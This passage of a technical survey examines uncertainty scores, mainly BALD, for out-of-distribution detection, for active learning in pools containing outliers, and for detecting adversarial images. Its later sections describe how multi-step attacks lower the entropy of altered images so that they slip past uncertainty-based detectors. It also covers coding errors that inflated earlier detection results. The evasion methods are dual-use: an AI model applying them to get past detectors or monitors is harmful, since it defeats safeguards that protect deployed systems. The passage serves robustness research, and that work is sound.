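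Text classifiers can do even worse. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96% of ordinary examples. With the threshold again set to pass 95% of these, more than 95% of examples from the SNLI collection and more than 92% from QNLI also passed. The scores were therefore almost worthless as detectors. The failure on QNLI matters more, because QNLI sets a different task, pairing questions with sentences that may contain the answer. SNLI poses the same three-way question about sentences from another source, so the model may well answer correctly.

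### Corrupted images

Corrupted images are like SNLI examples in that they come from a different source than the training data, but their correct answers may still be among the known classes. Mukhoti and colleagues compared detectors on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, using four network designs. Feature density outperformed the other single-network methods and often matched an ensemble. They scored the ensemble by total entropy, so the comparison does not show how BALD would have ranked these images.

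BALD may miss some corruptions. When Wimmer and colleagues degraded images by shrinking them, expected entropy rose and BALD usually stayed low. Removing detail can leave all the sampled models unsure in the same way, whereas adding something strange could make them disagree, as Smith and Gal's pixel blends did. Schweighofer and colleagues report that how closely different measures of uncertainty move together differs substantially between familiar and unfamiliar data, so a score's behaviour on clean test images is a poor guide to its behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

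Whether a detector should flag a corrupted image depends on its purpose. Li and colleagues point out that developers deliberately build classifiers to ignore such changes, by training on randomly altered copies of each image and choosing network designs that respond in the same way to an object wherever it appears. If this succeeds, every member of an ensemble makes nearly the same prediction for a noisy photograph of a truck as for a clean one, and the BALD score stays low. The low score is a failure if the detector is meant to notice that a camera has become dirty, but it is the right result if the detector is meant to find photographs that the classifier will get wrong.

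### Larger networks

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, so fewer unfamiliar images should have features like those of familiar ones. Li and colleagues found slow improvement when they repeated the oracle test on twelve networks of different sizes. With the largest, a vision transformer pretrained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score. The best of six practical detectors remained well below the oracle, and the gap did not close as the networks grew. All six used the features or logits of one network, so the experiment does not measure disagreement.

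A larger network could directly reduce disagreement. If it behaves like an average of four smaller networks with independent errors, the variance of the logit is divided by four. For small spreads, the BALD score falls in the same proportion, from 0.031 to about 0.008 for an input on the decision boundary with σ = 0.5. The ranking and the AUROC would hardly change if this happened to every input, but detection would get worse if it happened mainly to unfamiliar ones.

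In Mukhoti and colleagues' ensembles, BALD's AUROC does not consistently decline as the networks get larger. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNets, the largest, had the highest AUROCs for BALD on all three unfamiliar collections. Among those trained on CIFAR-100, BALD's AUROC on SVHN was lower for the Wide ResNets (0.770) than for the ResNet-50s (0.842), but total entropy's AUROC was also lower (0.795 against 0.834), so something other than a loss of disagreement must account for at least part of BALD's drop.

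Developers rarely train several very large networks from scratch. They usually take one pretrained network and vary only its last layer, as Hofman and colleagues did for Food-101, so the resulting networks share the same features. Even so, BALD scored between 0.971 and 0.999 at separating plates of food from house numbers and landscapes. A harder test would use dishes missing from the 101 classes, because their features are much more likely to match those of a familiar dish.

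## Active learning when the pool contains outliers

On an image benchmark for out-of-distribution detection, a high BALD score for an unfamiliar photograph counts as a success. In active learning, the same score sends the photograph to a labeller, who spends time on an input that may not improve the model. If BALD keeps choosing outliers, this is evidence that it detects them, even though it is a fault in an acquisition score.

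### Information about the wrong inputs

David MacKay warned in 1992 that the labels most informative about a model's parameters may belong to inputs far from those on which anyone needs predictions. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) builds on his work to explain why BALD tends to pick unusual inputs. The score depends only on the candidate input and the posterior, not on which inputs the finished model will have to handle. An input can therefore score highly because its label would settle the model's behaviour in a region that no future input will come from.

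In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example with a Gaussian process that predicts a number instead of a class. The prior variance and the label noise variance are both 1, and the correlation between the function's values at two inputs a distance d apart is e^(−d²). Suppose we need predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1 but collect labels at 10, 20, 30, …, 100. These inputs are so far apart that each label provides ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats, of new information about the function, for a total of 3.47 nats. The labels reveal almost nothing about the function between 0 and 1, because its correlation with even the nearest labelled point is below 10⁻³⁵. With more labels spaced farther apart, the total information grows without limit while the information useful for our predictions shrinks to zero.

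A larger pool can make this worse even if every input in it comes from the right distribution. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. A score that rises with distance from the mean will be highest for these extremes. Bickford Smith and colleagues found in an experiment that the accuracy of a model trained on inputs selected with BALD fell as they enlarged the pool.

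But BALD does not always rise with distance. In the earlier logistic regression it fell along some rays, and in the experiment with three overlapping clusters, BALD computed with dropout was near zero in the distant square. A learner using that score would not query the distant points. Its accuracy would benefit, so someone who looked only at accuracy would not notice that the score had failed to detect them.

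### Questions the models could not learn

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested acquisition scores on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph by picking from a fixed list. They compared random selection with seven alternatives: the lowest top-class probability, the entropy of a single network, total entropy with MC dropout, BALD with MC dropout, and three versions of a rule designed to leave no unlabelled input far from a labelled one. The tests covered five models and four datasets, which ranged from about 4,000 questions about food with 20 possible answers to 900,000 computer-generated questions with 1,842 possible answers. Each run started with 5% to 50% of the pool labelled and added 10% at a time.

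No active learning method reliably beat random selection. Choosing the examples with the lowest top-class probability helped slightly with one model on questions about sports, but with LXMERT, a large pretrained model, the methods did worse than random selection on the same questions.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer on each pass through the data. For 25–30% of the questions, this probability stayed low on every pass. BALD and the lowest-probability rule both chose many of these hard questions early and concentrated on easier ones only when few hard ones were left. Random selection chose hard questions in proportion to their share of the pool, so it reached the easier ones sooner.

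Karamcheti and colleagues then read a sample of the hard questions from the two largest datasets and found that they all fell into a few groups. Some of the questions written by people required the model to read text in the photograph ("What is the first word on the black car?"), and others required outside knowledge. Some of the computer-generated questions had several correct answers ("What is on the shelf?"), and others needed several steps of reasoning. The researchers call these questions collective outliers because they differ from the rest of the data as a group, even though each one may look normal on its own.

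Removing the hard questions restored the advantage of active learning. With half of the pool removed, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. The gain was smaller with 25% of the pool removed, and smaller still with 10%. This is good evidence that the hard questions caused much of active learning's poor performance, but the test removed other questions too. Hard questions made up at most 30% of the pool, so at least two-fifths of the removed half must have been of other kinds. Choosing which questions to remove also requires the correct answers to the whole pool, which a real learner would not have.

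BALD chose ambiguous questions even though it is meant to discount ambiguity. It can do so only once the sampled models have learned to agree on how probable each answer is. With nearly two thousand possible answers and few labels, they may still disagree. Questions about text in the photograph usually have one correct answer, but a network that cannot read has no way to find it. BALD assumes that one of the sampled models is right and that each label helps to identify it. If none of them can read, a label may change the weights without improving the answers to other questions.

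This experiment only weakly supports using BALD for detection. The hard questions come from the same datasets as the others, so they are not OOD in the usual sense. A high score on them could still indicate that the answer is likely to be wrong, and Karamcheti and colleagues suggest building systems that decline to answer such questions. But selecting questions by lowest top-class probability, which needs only one network, picked out the same kind of question, so measuring disagreement was unnecessary.

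### Measuring information about predictions

Kirsch and colleagues propose to count only the information that improves relevant predictions. They start from a target distribution, the distribution of the inputs on which people will use the model. The expected predictive information gain (EPIG) of a candidate input is the average amount by which its label would reduce the entropy of the prediction at an input drawn from the target distribution:

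EPIG(x) = mean over x\* of I(y; y\* | x, x\*)

Here x is the candidate, y its unknown label, x\* a target input and y\* its unknown label. MacKay had introduced the same quantity as mean marginal information gain. One estimates it by checking whether the sampled models' predictions for the two inputs vary together. If the models that give class 1 a higher probability for the candidate also tend to do so for the target, the candidate's label will help predict the target's.

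EPIG can never exceed BALD, and it can be much lower. The candidate's label affects the prediction at the target only by giving information about the parameters, so it cannot give more information about the prediction than about the parameters.

The earlier logistic regression shows how large the difference can be. Its two weights are independent, with values of 3 ± 1 and 0 ± 1. In this example, every target input has features (1, 0), and the pool contains one such input and an outlier at (0, 5).

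| Candidate | BALD score | EPIG |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input (1, 0) | 0.029 | 0.002 |
| Outlier (0, 5) | 0.451 | 0 |

BALD ranks the outlier first, with a score about 15 times the next highest. The outlier's label would provide much information about the second weight, but every target prediction multiplies that weight by zero. If the target inputs were at (1, 0.1) instead, the outlier's EPIG would rise to about 0.0002, still less than a tenth of the familiar input's. EPIG is therefore the better acquisition score here, but it would be useless as a detector because it is low both for inputs the model has already learned well and for inputs unrelated to the task.

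EPIG takes a lot of computation when a learner chooses many inputs at once, so Kirsch and colleagues used a variant for their experiments with outliers. The joint expected predictive information gain (JEPIG) measures information about the labels of a whole set of target inputs together. It equals the candidate's current BALD score minus the score that would remain if the model also had labels for the target set. To estimate the remaining score, they train a second network on the first network's predictions for the target inputs. A familiar candidate's score should fall sharply when the model learns from similar inputs, while an outlier should keep most of its score, which makes the difference close to zero. MacKay had dismissed a similar measure because it coincides with BALD in linear regression with constant noise, but classifiers rarely have constant noise.

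The remainder may be a better detector than BALD itself, because it measures the disagreement that labels from the target distribution would not remove. It would not flag a familiar input whose BALD score is high only because labels are scarce. Kirsch and colleagues used the remainder only to correct the acquisition score and did not test it as a detector.

One experiment compared JEPIG with BALD on a pool that mixed handwritten digits from MNIST with clothing from Fashion-MNIST, using one collection as the target. JEPIG was given 2,000 unlabelled target images. When a score chose an image from the other collection, the experimenters either rejected it or trained the network to give every class the same probability on it. JEPIG led to better accuracy than BALD in every combination of target collection and method of handling irrelevant images, and it chose fewer irrelevant images in all but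 one. With CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers, JEPIG chose fewer irrelevant images and led to better accuracy in all but one combination.

The results suggest that BALD's preference for outliers extends to real images, but comparing BALD with JEPIG does not show how strong that preference is. BALD could choose more irrelevant images than JEPIG and still choose fewer than random selection would.

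### Finding the target inputs

EPIG and JEPIG require examples of target inputs, but not their labels. When no examples are available, Bickford Smith and colleagues draw them from the pool and report that this can still work well compared with BALD. How well this approach works should depend on whether the outliers resemble one another.

Suppose that 10% of the inputs used as targets in the logistic regression are outliers at (0, 5). A label on one outlier is then informative about all the others, and the outlier's EPIG rises from zero to 0.027, again about 14 times the familiar input's. In this example, a share of 1% would be enough to rank the outlier first. If each outlier instead had its own feature with an independent weight, a label on one would give no information about the rest, and its EPIG would stay near zero. EPIG with targets drawn from the pool should therefore give low scores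 to isolated outliers, but may still give high scores to collective outliers like those in visual question answering.

An older remedy directly reduces the scores of rare inputs. Mehrjou, Khodabandeh and Mori (2018), in *Distribution Aware Active Learning*, multiply the entropy of the prediction by an estimate of the input's density, raised to a power that sets how much density matters. In a toy example with two classes and scattered outliers, this lowered the outliers' ranking. However, they estimated the density from data without outliers, which a learner with a contaminated pool would not have.

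Low density can help a detector flag an unusual input, but it is a poor reason to leave that input unlabelled in active learning. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that a rare input may share features with common ones, so labelling it can improve many predictions. They also point out that, for high-dimensional inputs, density does not reliably show which ones are unrepresentative.

### Why the loss matters

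A good detector may be a poor acquisition score for reasons other than outliers. Hofman and colleagues compared the log-loss, Brier and zero-one measures of disagreement on OOD detection and active learning. The log-loss measure, BALD, had the highest AUROC throughout for OOD detection. For active learning, they used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and four collections of medical images, with MC dropout to sample the models. They started with between 100 and 1,000 labelled images, depending on the collection, and added the same number in each of 50 rounds. Choosing images by the zero-one measure gave the lowest error rate for a given number of labels on all six collections.

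Two inputs to a two-class model show why. At input A, half of the sampled models give class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.6. At input B, half give class 1 a probability of 0.6 and the other half give it 0.4.

| | BALD score | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.143 | 0 |
| Input B | 0.020 | 0.1 |

BALD ranks A far above B because the models' probabilities differ much more at A. But all the models predict class 1 at A, so finding out which of them is right would not change the answer there, whereas it might at B. The error rate counts only wrong answers, so resolving the disagreement at B is more useful for reducing it. Log loss also penalises right answers given with the wrong probability, so resolving the disagreement at A might reduce it more. Hofman and colleagues scored active learning only by error rate, so their experiments do not show whether BALD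 would do best under log loss.

Variation in confidence can help detect outliers even when all the sampled networks predict the same label. If a vehicle classifier receives a photograph of a dog, every sampled network may label it a truck, some with near certainty and others with much less confidence. Ordinary photographs of trucks may produce no such variation. In that case BALD scores the dog higher than the trucks, while the zero-one measure is zero for both and so cannot rank them.

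Hofman and colleagues' experiments show that the best measure can change with the task, but not that BALD wasted labels on outliers. The paper describes no outliers in the active-learning pools, and on clean data BALD may have done worse only because it chose inputs like A.

### BALD against total entropy

In a different comparison, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found that acquiring labels with BALD led to better predictions than using total entropy, on set-ups from two earlier studies of active learning. This is puzzling if BALD works by estimating how much unlimited data would reduce uncertainty, because total entropy tended to estimate that reduction more accurately in the same set-ups. The paper suggests that BALD does well because it is closer to the reduction from one more label, which matters more than the long-run reduction when only a few labels will be acquired.

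A second possible explanation is that a score can be a poor estimator and still work well for choosing which inputs to label, because that choice depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that unlimited data would reduce the entropy by 0.6 nats at one input and by 0.3 at another, where the labels are noisier. As estimates of these reductions, total entropies of 0.65 and 0.69 have an average error of 0.22 but put the noisier input first. BALD scores of 0.10 and 0.01 have a larger average error, about 0.40, but put the inputs in the right order. Detection also depends on order, so BALD's faults as an estimator do not by themselves make it a poor detector.

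### From chosen inputs to a detector

An acquisition experiment shows only which inputs score highest, but a detector has to rank all of them. Suppose a pool contains 90,000 ordinary inputs and 10,000 outliers, and a learner picks the 100 inputs with the highest scores. If 100 outliers score above everything else and the other 9,900 score below every ordinary input, all the picks are outliers, yet the AUROC is 0.01. If instead 900 ordinary inputs score highest and all the outliers come next, none of the picks is an outlier, yet the AUROC is 0.99. The picks don't show how many outliers received low scores or how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause.

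The model also changes during the experiment. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a network to give uniform predictions on the irrelevant images it had selected, the sampled models would have come to agree on similar images, lowering those images' BALD scores. The number of irrelevant images selected over a whole run therefore reflects both how well the score initially detects them and the effect of training on them. Their runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN also began with only five labelled images, so most ordinary photographs would have been unfamiliar to the model at first too. Since they knew which dataset each image came from, they could have measured detection directly by scoring the whole pool before each round and calculating the AUROC.

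## Tests on adversarial images

An attacker makes an adversarial image by searching for an input that the model gets wrong, whereas outliers get into an active-learning pool by accident. The search can also favour inputs with low uncertainty scores. Early studies nevertheless reported that adversarial images had high scores. The main positive result for BALD came from a test with coding errors, and it disappeared when other researchers corrected the errors.

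### The off-manifold hypothesis

Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels. Researchers often picture them as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. Smith and Gal build on the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off this manifold, where no training examples constrain the model's predictions. If so, a detector could find them by measuring each image's distance from the manifold.

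Smith and Gal see no good way to measure an image's distance from the manifold directly. Pixel differences are a poor guide to how similar two images look, and models of image density are hard to scale to so many dimensions. Smith and Gal therefore use disagreement between sampled models as a substitute. Total entropy should also rise off the manifold, but it is high for ambiguous images on the manifold too, which would cause false positives. Smith and Gal suspect that earlier studies missed this problem because they tested too few ambiguous images.

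The manifold hypothesis is one of several explanations for adversarial images. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that these images work partly because network layers respond nearly linearly, which lets many small changes to pixels add up to a large change in the output. Smith and Gal consider many of the alternatives compatible with the manifold hypothesis, but linearity would be bad for BALD.

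Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 pixels as inputs, and each weight has a mean size of 0.01 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.05 in the most damaging direction shifts the mean logit by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, which is enough to make a confident correct prediction confidently wrong. The shift varies between sampled models with a standard deviation of only 0.05, because the independent errors in the weights mostly cancel. The attack therefore shifts every model's logit by nearly the same amount and adds almost no disagreement. Random changes of the same size to each pixel would add just as much disagreement, without the large shift in the mean.

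An input off the manifold gets a high BALD score only if the sampled models also extrapolate differently there. The digit maps showed confident predictions in some regions far from the training images. Some adversarial inputs are on the manifold, such as those Bekasov and Murray found on the spheres that the training data came from.

### Early reports of detection

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained four kinds of Bayesian neural network on MNIST, including one with MC dropout. They attacked each network with a single-step method that lowered the averaged probability of the correct digit. They computed the BALD score, which they call MUMMI, along with total entropy and the share of sampled networks whose predicted class differed from the most common prediction. All three scores rose as the attack grew stronger, and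 they also rose when the images came from an attack on a separate, ordinary network.

Random noise raised the scores in much the same way. Rawat and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as far from the training data. It also means that a detector would flag a harmless noisy digit as readily as an adversarial one. In the linear example, the added disagreement depends on the size of the change and not on its direction, which may explain why noise and adversarial changes have similar effects.

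The study plots scores but reports no AUROC, so it does not show how well any score would separate altered digits from ordinary ones. Some of the attacks were also very visible. The detailed comparison of scores uses changes of up to half the full brightness range, enough to turn black and white pixels the same grey. The networks were not reliably uncertain on inputs unlike the digits, since one gave confident predictions on two kinds of pure noise.

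In 2017, Reuben Feinman and colleagues claimed that the variance of a dropout network's predictions could detect adversarial images. Later that year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked this detector and others. Smith and Gal describe the dropout method as a partial exception in a survey where every other defence failed, while Feng, Rudner and colleagues say in *Attacking Bayes* (2024) that Carlini and Wagner broke it. Both descriptions can be true if the method made attacks harder without preventing them. Carlini and Wagner also observed that many defences that work on MNIST fail on other images, which is one reason Smith and Gal moved to photographs.

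### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal's classifier distinguished photographs of cats from those of dogs. They took a ResNet already trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer and added dropout just before the new one. They ran each image through the network 20 times with dropout on, and each run served as a sampled model. The layers before the dropout stayed fixed.

The tests used three attacks that tried to change the classifier's answer without altering any pixel by more than a set limit. The fast gradient method makes one large change, while the basic iterative and momentum iterative methods make a series of smaller ones. The detector had to rank the altered photographs above the negatives, a mix of ordinary test photographs and copies with random noise added. The table gives the AUROC, with the pixel limit measured on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

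| Attack | Limit | Entropy, dropout off | Total entropy, dropout | BALD, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Fast gradient | 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| Fast gradient | 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| Momentum iterative | 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 |

An AUROC of 0.071 means that a randomly chosen altered photograph had higher total entropy than a randomly chosen negative only 7% of the time. The network's predictions were usually more confident for the altered photographs than for the others. This would be expected from attacks that keep pushing the prediction towards the wrong class after the photograph is already misclassified.

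BALD was the only score that ranked the altered photographs above the negatives for all three attacks, and Smith and Gal conclude that only BALD was useful. They suggest that many ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the model, which would raise their total entropy but not their BALD scores.

Reversing total entropy, so that it flags unusually certain predictions, would change its results from 0.071 to 0.929 and from 0.048 to 0.952, both far better than BALD. Taken at face value, these figures mean that excessive agreement on the wrong answer was a stronger sign of an attack than disagreement. However, an attacker could easily evade such a detector by stopping as soon as the wrong answer was about as certain as an ordinary right one.

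BALD's advantage was also small on the single-step attack. Among the photographs that changed the classifier's answer, its AUROC on this attack was 0.497 at the lower limit, no better than chance. On the other two attacks it was 0.733 and 0.669.

In Smith and Gal's tests, attacks succeeded more often against dropout networks than against ordinary ones, although Smith and Gal say that dropout networks are harder to attack. At the lower limit, the basic iterative method changed the network's answer for 90% of photographs with dropout and 76% without. The momentum method changed it for 92% with dropout and 74% without.

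The design would also have limited what BALD could detect, even with correct code. Only the final layer varied, as in Hofman and colleagues' tests with dropout, so an attack that gave a cat image the features of a typical dog would not have increased the disagreement that BALD measures.

### Errors in the cats-and-dogs test

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three errors.

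The first problem is that the code left batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations inside a network, in training mode. In this mode, the step uses the average and spread of the images in the current batch, whereas a finished network should use fixed values. Smith and Gal also scored the ordinary, adversarial and noisy photographs in separate groups, although a real detector would not receive its inputs already sorted. A photograph's score could therefore depend on the others in its group, all of the same kind, and the detector may have responded to the group rather than the attack.

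The second error was in the noisy photographs. Their pixel values covered a range of about 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. Most pixels became 0 or 1, so the photographs lost nearly all their detail and looked very similar to one another. These images counted as negatives, and their very low BALD scores made BALD look better at detecting attacks than it was.

The noisy photographs among the negatives could have produced the whole positive result. An AUROC against a mixture of negatives is the average of the AUROCs against each kind, weighted by their shares. If half of the negatives were noisy photographs and every one of them scored below every adversarial photograph, an overall AUROC of 0.728 would correspond to 0.456 against ordinary photographs alone, slightly worse than chance.

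The noisy photographs might also explain part of total entropy's poor result, if the sampled models agreed that these images could be either animal, which would make total entropy high and BALD low. But even if every noisy photograph had higher total entropy than every adversarial one, an overall AUROC of 0.071 would still mean an AUROC of 0.142 against the ordinary photographs, so the attacks would still have made the classifier more certain than usual.

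The third error, which affected the attacks, was that the code applied softmax twice. Softmax turns a classifier's logits into probabilities, so the second application treats probabilities as logits and makes them much more even. With two classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.73, and with ten classes it becomes 0.23. Feng and colleagues say that this weakens attacks because they rely on a distorted measure of the model's certainty.

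This third error probably mattered least in the cats-and-dogs test. With only two classes, a second softmax never changes which of two predictions gives the correct class the higher probability, so, apart from rounding, it should not change whether these particular attacks raise or lower each pixel's value. With more than two classes, a second softmax can change both.

With the errors corrected, Feng and colleagues found no sign that either total entropy or BALD detected the attacks. They rejected more and more of the most uncertain inputs and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy should have risen if this removed the adversarial photographs, but it stayed flat or fell for both scores, and BALD had no advantage. Feng and colleagues did not recompute the AUROC, so their curves cannot be compared directly with the original figures.

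They then tried two stronger attacks. The first made more small changes than the original attacks. The second fooled the network with dropout off, then lowered the uncertainty of the dropout network's prediction. It cut accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector.

This is direct evidence about BALD, but it comes from a single classifier with dropout in one layer. It removes the best early evidence that BALD detects adversarial photographs, but leaves open how BALD would do with a better set of sampled models.

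The same review found errors in three other papers, which had claimed that Bayesian networks keep answering correctly under attack. Two of them had reported that networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under an iterative attack, but Feng and colleagues obtained 2%. With variational inference, the reported accuracy was 94% and the corrected accuracy was 0.07%. These results measure accuracy, not detection, but all the errors made Bayesian networks look better than they were.

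### Attacks on four kinds of Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues also ran their own tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They sampled models with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MC dropout, and two kinds of variational inference, one over the network's weights and one over the functions it computes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for large networks, so they used it only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a network of about 100,000 weights.

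The tests compared three attacks. The first made one large change to the image to lower the averaged probability of the right class, and the second made 40 smaller changes for the same purpose. The third began like the second, then also lowered total entropy while keeping the image within the same distance of the original. In all three, the attacker had full access to the model and could sample from its posterior.

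The Bayesian networks were about as easy to fool as ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the 40-step attack reduced accuracy from 93–95% to 4–5%. On MNIST, it reduced the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network from 99.3% to 0.6%.

To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of ordinary and altered images and rejected those with the highest total entropy first. They then averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates, a score they call "average selective accuracy". A random detector scores 50%, because half of the remaining answers are right at every rejection rate.

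Feng and colleagues give 87.5% as the best possible score and 12.5% as the worst, if the classifier gets every ordinary image right and every altered one wrong. These limits assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the detector rejects more images, but it follows a curve, because each rejection also reduces the number of images left. For example, when a perfect detector has rejected a quarter of the images, the correctly classified half of the original set makes up 67% of the images left, whereas a straight line would give 75%. Averaging along the curve gives ½ + ½ ln 2, or 84.7%, as the best score, and ½ − ½ ln 2, or 15.3%, as the worst.

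| Images | Sampling method | One step | 40 steps | 40 steps, then lower entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | MC dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Variational, weights | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Variational, functions | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MC dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
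| Fashion-MNIST | Variational, weights | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational, functions | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, weights | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, functions | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The one-step scores look good partly because the attack was weak. Some exceed 84.7% because the classifier still got many of the altered images right. For example, the network with variational inference over functions classified 42% of the altered digits correctly. Random noise of a similar size did little harm, and scores were at least 97.9% when noisy images replaced the adversarial ones.

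The results reverse with 40 steps. For every sampling method except Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the score is well below 50%, so the detector rejects ordinary images before altered ones. This happens even though the 40-step attack lowers uncertainty only as a side effect. Adding a second stage that targets entropy usually made detection slightly worse, but it did not help the attacker in two of the eleven rows.

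The difference between one step and 40 also matters for interpreting the positive results of 2017. Rawat and colleagues used a single-step attack, which often leaves an image in a region where the models are uncertain. Their finding that uncertainty rises under attack may hold for that attack but not for a more thorough one.

With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, total entropy scored 60.2% on MNIST, so it still had some value as a detector. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 41.3%, below chance but above every approximate method. These results give some support to Smith and Gal's view that dropout fails partly because it approximates the posterior poorly. The advantage over approximate methods was too small to make a reliable detector, and nobody knows whether it would persist in larger networks.

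Feng and colleagues used limits on pixel changes that are standard in robustness research. They did not measure how detection changes under smaller limits, which force the attacker to stay closer to the original image. At these smaller limits, their Bayesian networks were no more accurate than ordinary ones, and accuracy varied considerably with the random start and training settings.

### What these results imply for BALD

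In these tests, Feng and colleagues used only total entropy, both to attack images and to reject them, because they had found no advantage for BALD in the cats-and-dogs test. BALD is therefore largely untested against these attacks, and an image that ranks low by total entropy does not necessarily rank low by BALD.

A few models that disagree with the rest would be enough for BALD to detect an attack that total entropy misses. For example, if half of the models give the right class of an ordinary image a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.97, the image has a total entropy of 0.098 and a BALD score of 0.003. If an attack then makes 99 models in 100 give a wrong class a probability of 1, while the other gives the right class a probability of 1, the altered image has a total entropy of 0.056, all of it from disagreement between models. Total entropy therefore ranks the altered image as less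 suspicious than the original, but its BALD score is about 20 times as high.

Feng and colleagues' log-loss figures suggest that few networks disagreed in this way, at least with the three approximate methods. On MNIST, under the attack that also lowered entropy, these methods had an average log loss of between 10.0 and 10.8 nats on the answers the detector accepted. A loss of 10 nats means that the averaged prediction gave the right class a probability of about 0.00005. If this is an average over 100 sampled networks, as in the paper's accuracy tests, none of the 100 can have given the right class a probability above 0.005. The networks could still have predicted different wrong classes, but substantial disagreement of that kind would have raised the total entropy, which was low.

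With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the average loss was only 4.5 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.01. With a probability that high, one network in 100 could disagree with the rest. BALD might therefore outperform total entropy when the sampled models come from a good approximation to the posterior, and a direct test would be most informative in that case.

The attack that lowers total entropy also lowers the upper limit on BALD, but it partly works by lowering expected entropy, which BALD does not include. An attacker trying to evade BALD directly would need to make the models give the same prediction, but that prediction could be uncertain. This would give the attacker more acceptable targets than an attack on total entropy would. However, a score computed from a few random samples gives the attacker's search a noisier signal. None of these experiments shows which effect would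 be larger.

### Altering unfamiliar images

An attacker can also start with an image that belongs to none of the classes and alter it to lower the model's uncertainty. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing equal numbers of ordinary and OOD images, then altering only the OOD images to reduce their total entropy. Every answer to an OOD image is wrong, so average selective accuracy has the same best and worst values as before.

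For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar images, the score fell from between 77.5% and 80.5%, depending on the sampling method, to between 15.2% and 15.3% after the 40-step attack. This is essentially the worst possible score, so nearly every altered house number must have had lower total entropy than nearly every ordinary photograph. A one-step attack lowered the score only slightly, to between 73% and 78%.

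Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again did better than the other methods. On MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST clothing as the unfamiliar images, its score fell from 83.9% to 47.2%, while theirs fell from about 84% to between 15% and 20%. However, 47.2% is still slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

These results make the OOD benchmarks weaker evidence about security. The same kind of score that separates unaltered house numbers from photographs can rank them the wrong way round after small changes to the images. This test also used only total entropy, so it is unknown whether BALD would fail as badly.

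An attacker may instead want to make ordinary images look unfamiliar, so that the detector rejects inputs the classifier would have handled correctly. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tests this attack and its opposite on a small network with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained with variational inference. The familiar images were MNIST digits, and the unfamiliar ones were letters from notMNIST. The first attack pushed the averaged prediction for a digit towards an even split between the classes. Large enough changes to the images made total entropy nearly useless for telling digits from letters. The opposite attack lowered the total entropy of the letters, but was harder.

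That asymmetry conflicts with Feng and colleagues' results, where hiding unfamiliar images was easy. The studies used different attacks and networks of very different sizes, so the comparison does not show why the results differ.

BALD may be less vulnerable to the false alarms. Moving a digit to a well-sampled decision boundary raises total entropy to its maximum, but hardly raises BALD if all the models become uncertain in the same way. To get a high BALD score, an attacker would have to find a change that makes the models confident in different answers. The 2025 tests measure total entropy, so they do not show how often such changes exist.

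### Gaussian processes

Poor sampling cannot explain every failure. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel becomes more uncertain away from its training examples by design, so under the off-manifold hypothesis it should detect adversarial images better than a neural network does. Kathrin Grosse and her coauthors tested this twice, using variance instead of BALD to measure uncertainty.

In the first study, *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues trained Gaussian process classifiers on four tasks: spam, malware, and two pairs of MNIST digits. They recorded the range that contained the variance of 95% of ordinary test examples, and rejected any input outside it. They did the same with the mean output. This rule also catches inputs with unusually low uncertainty, which an upper threshold on BALD would miss.

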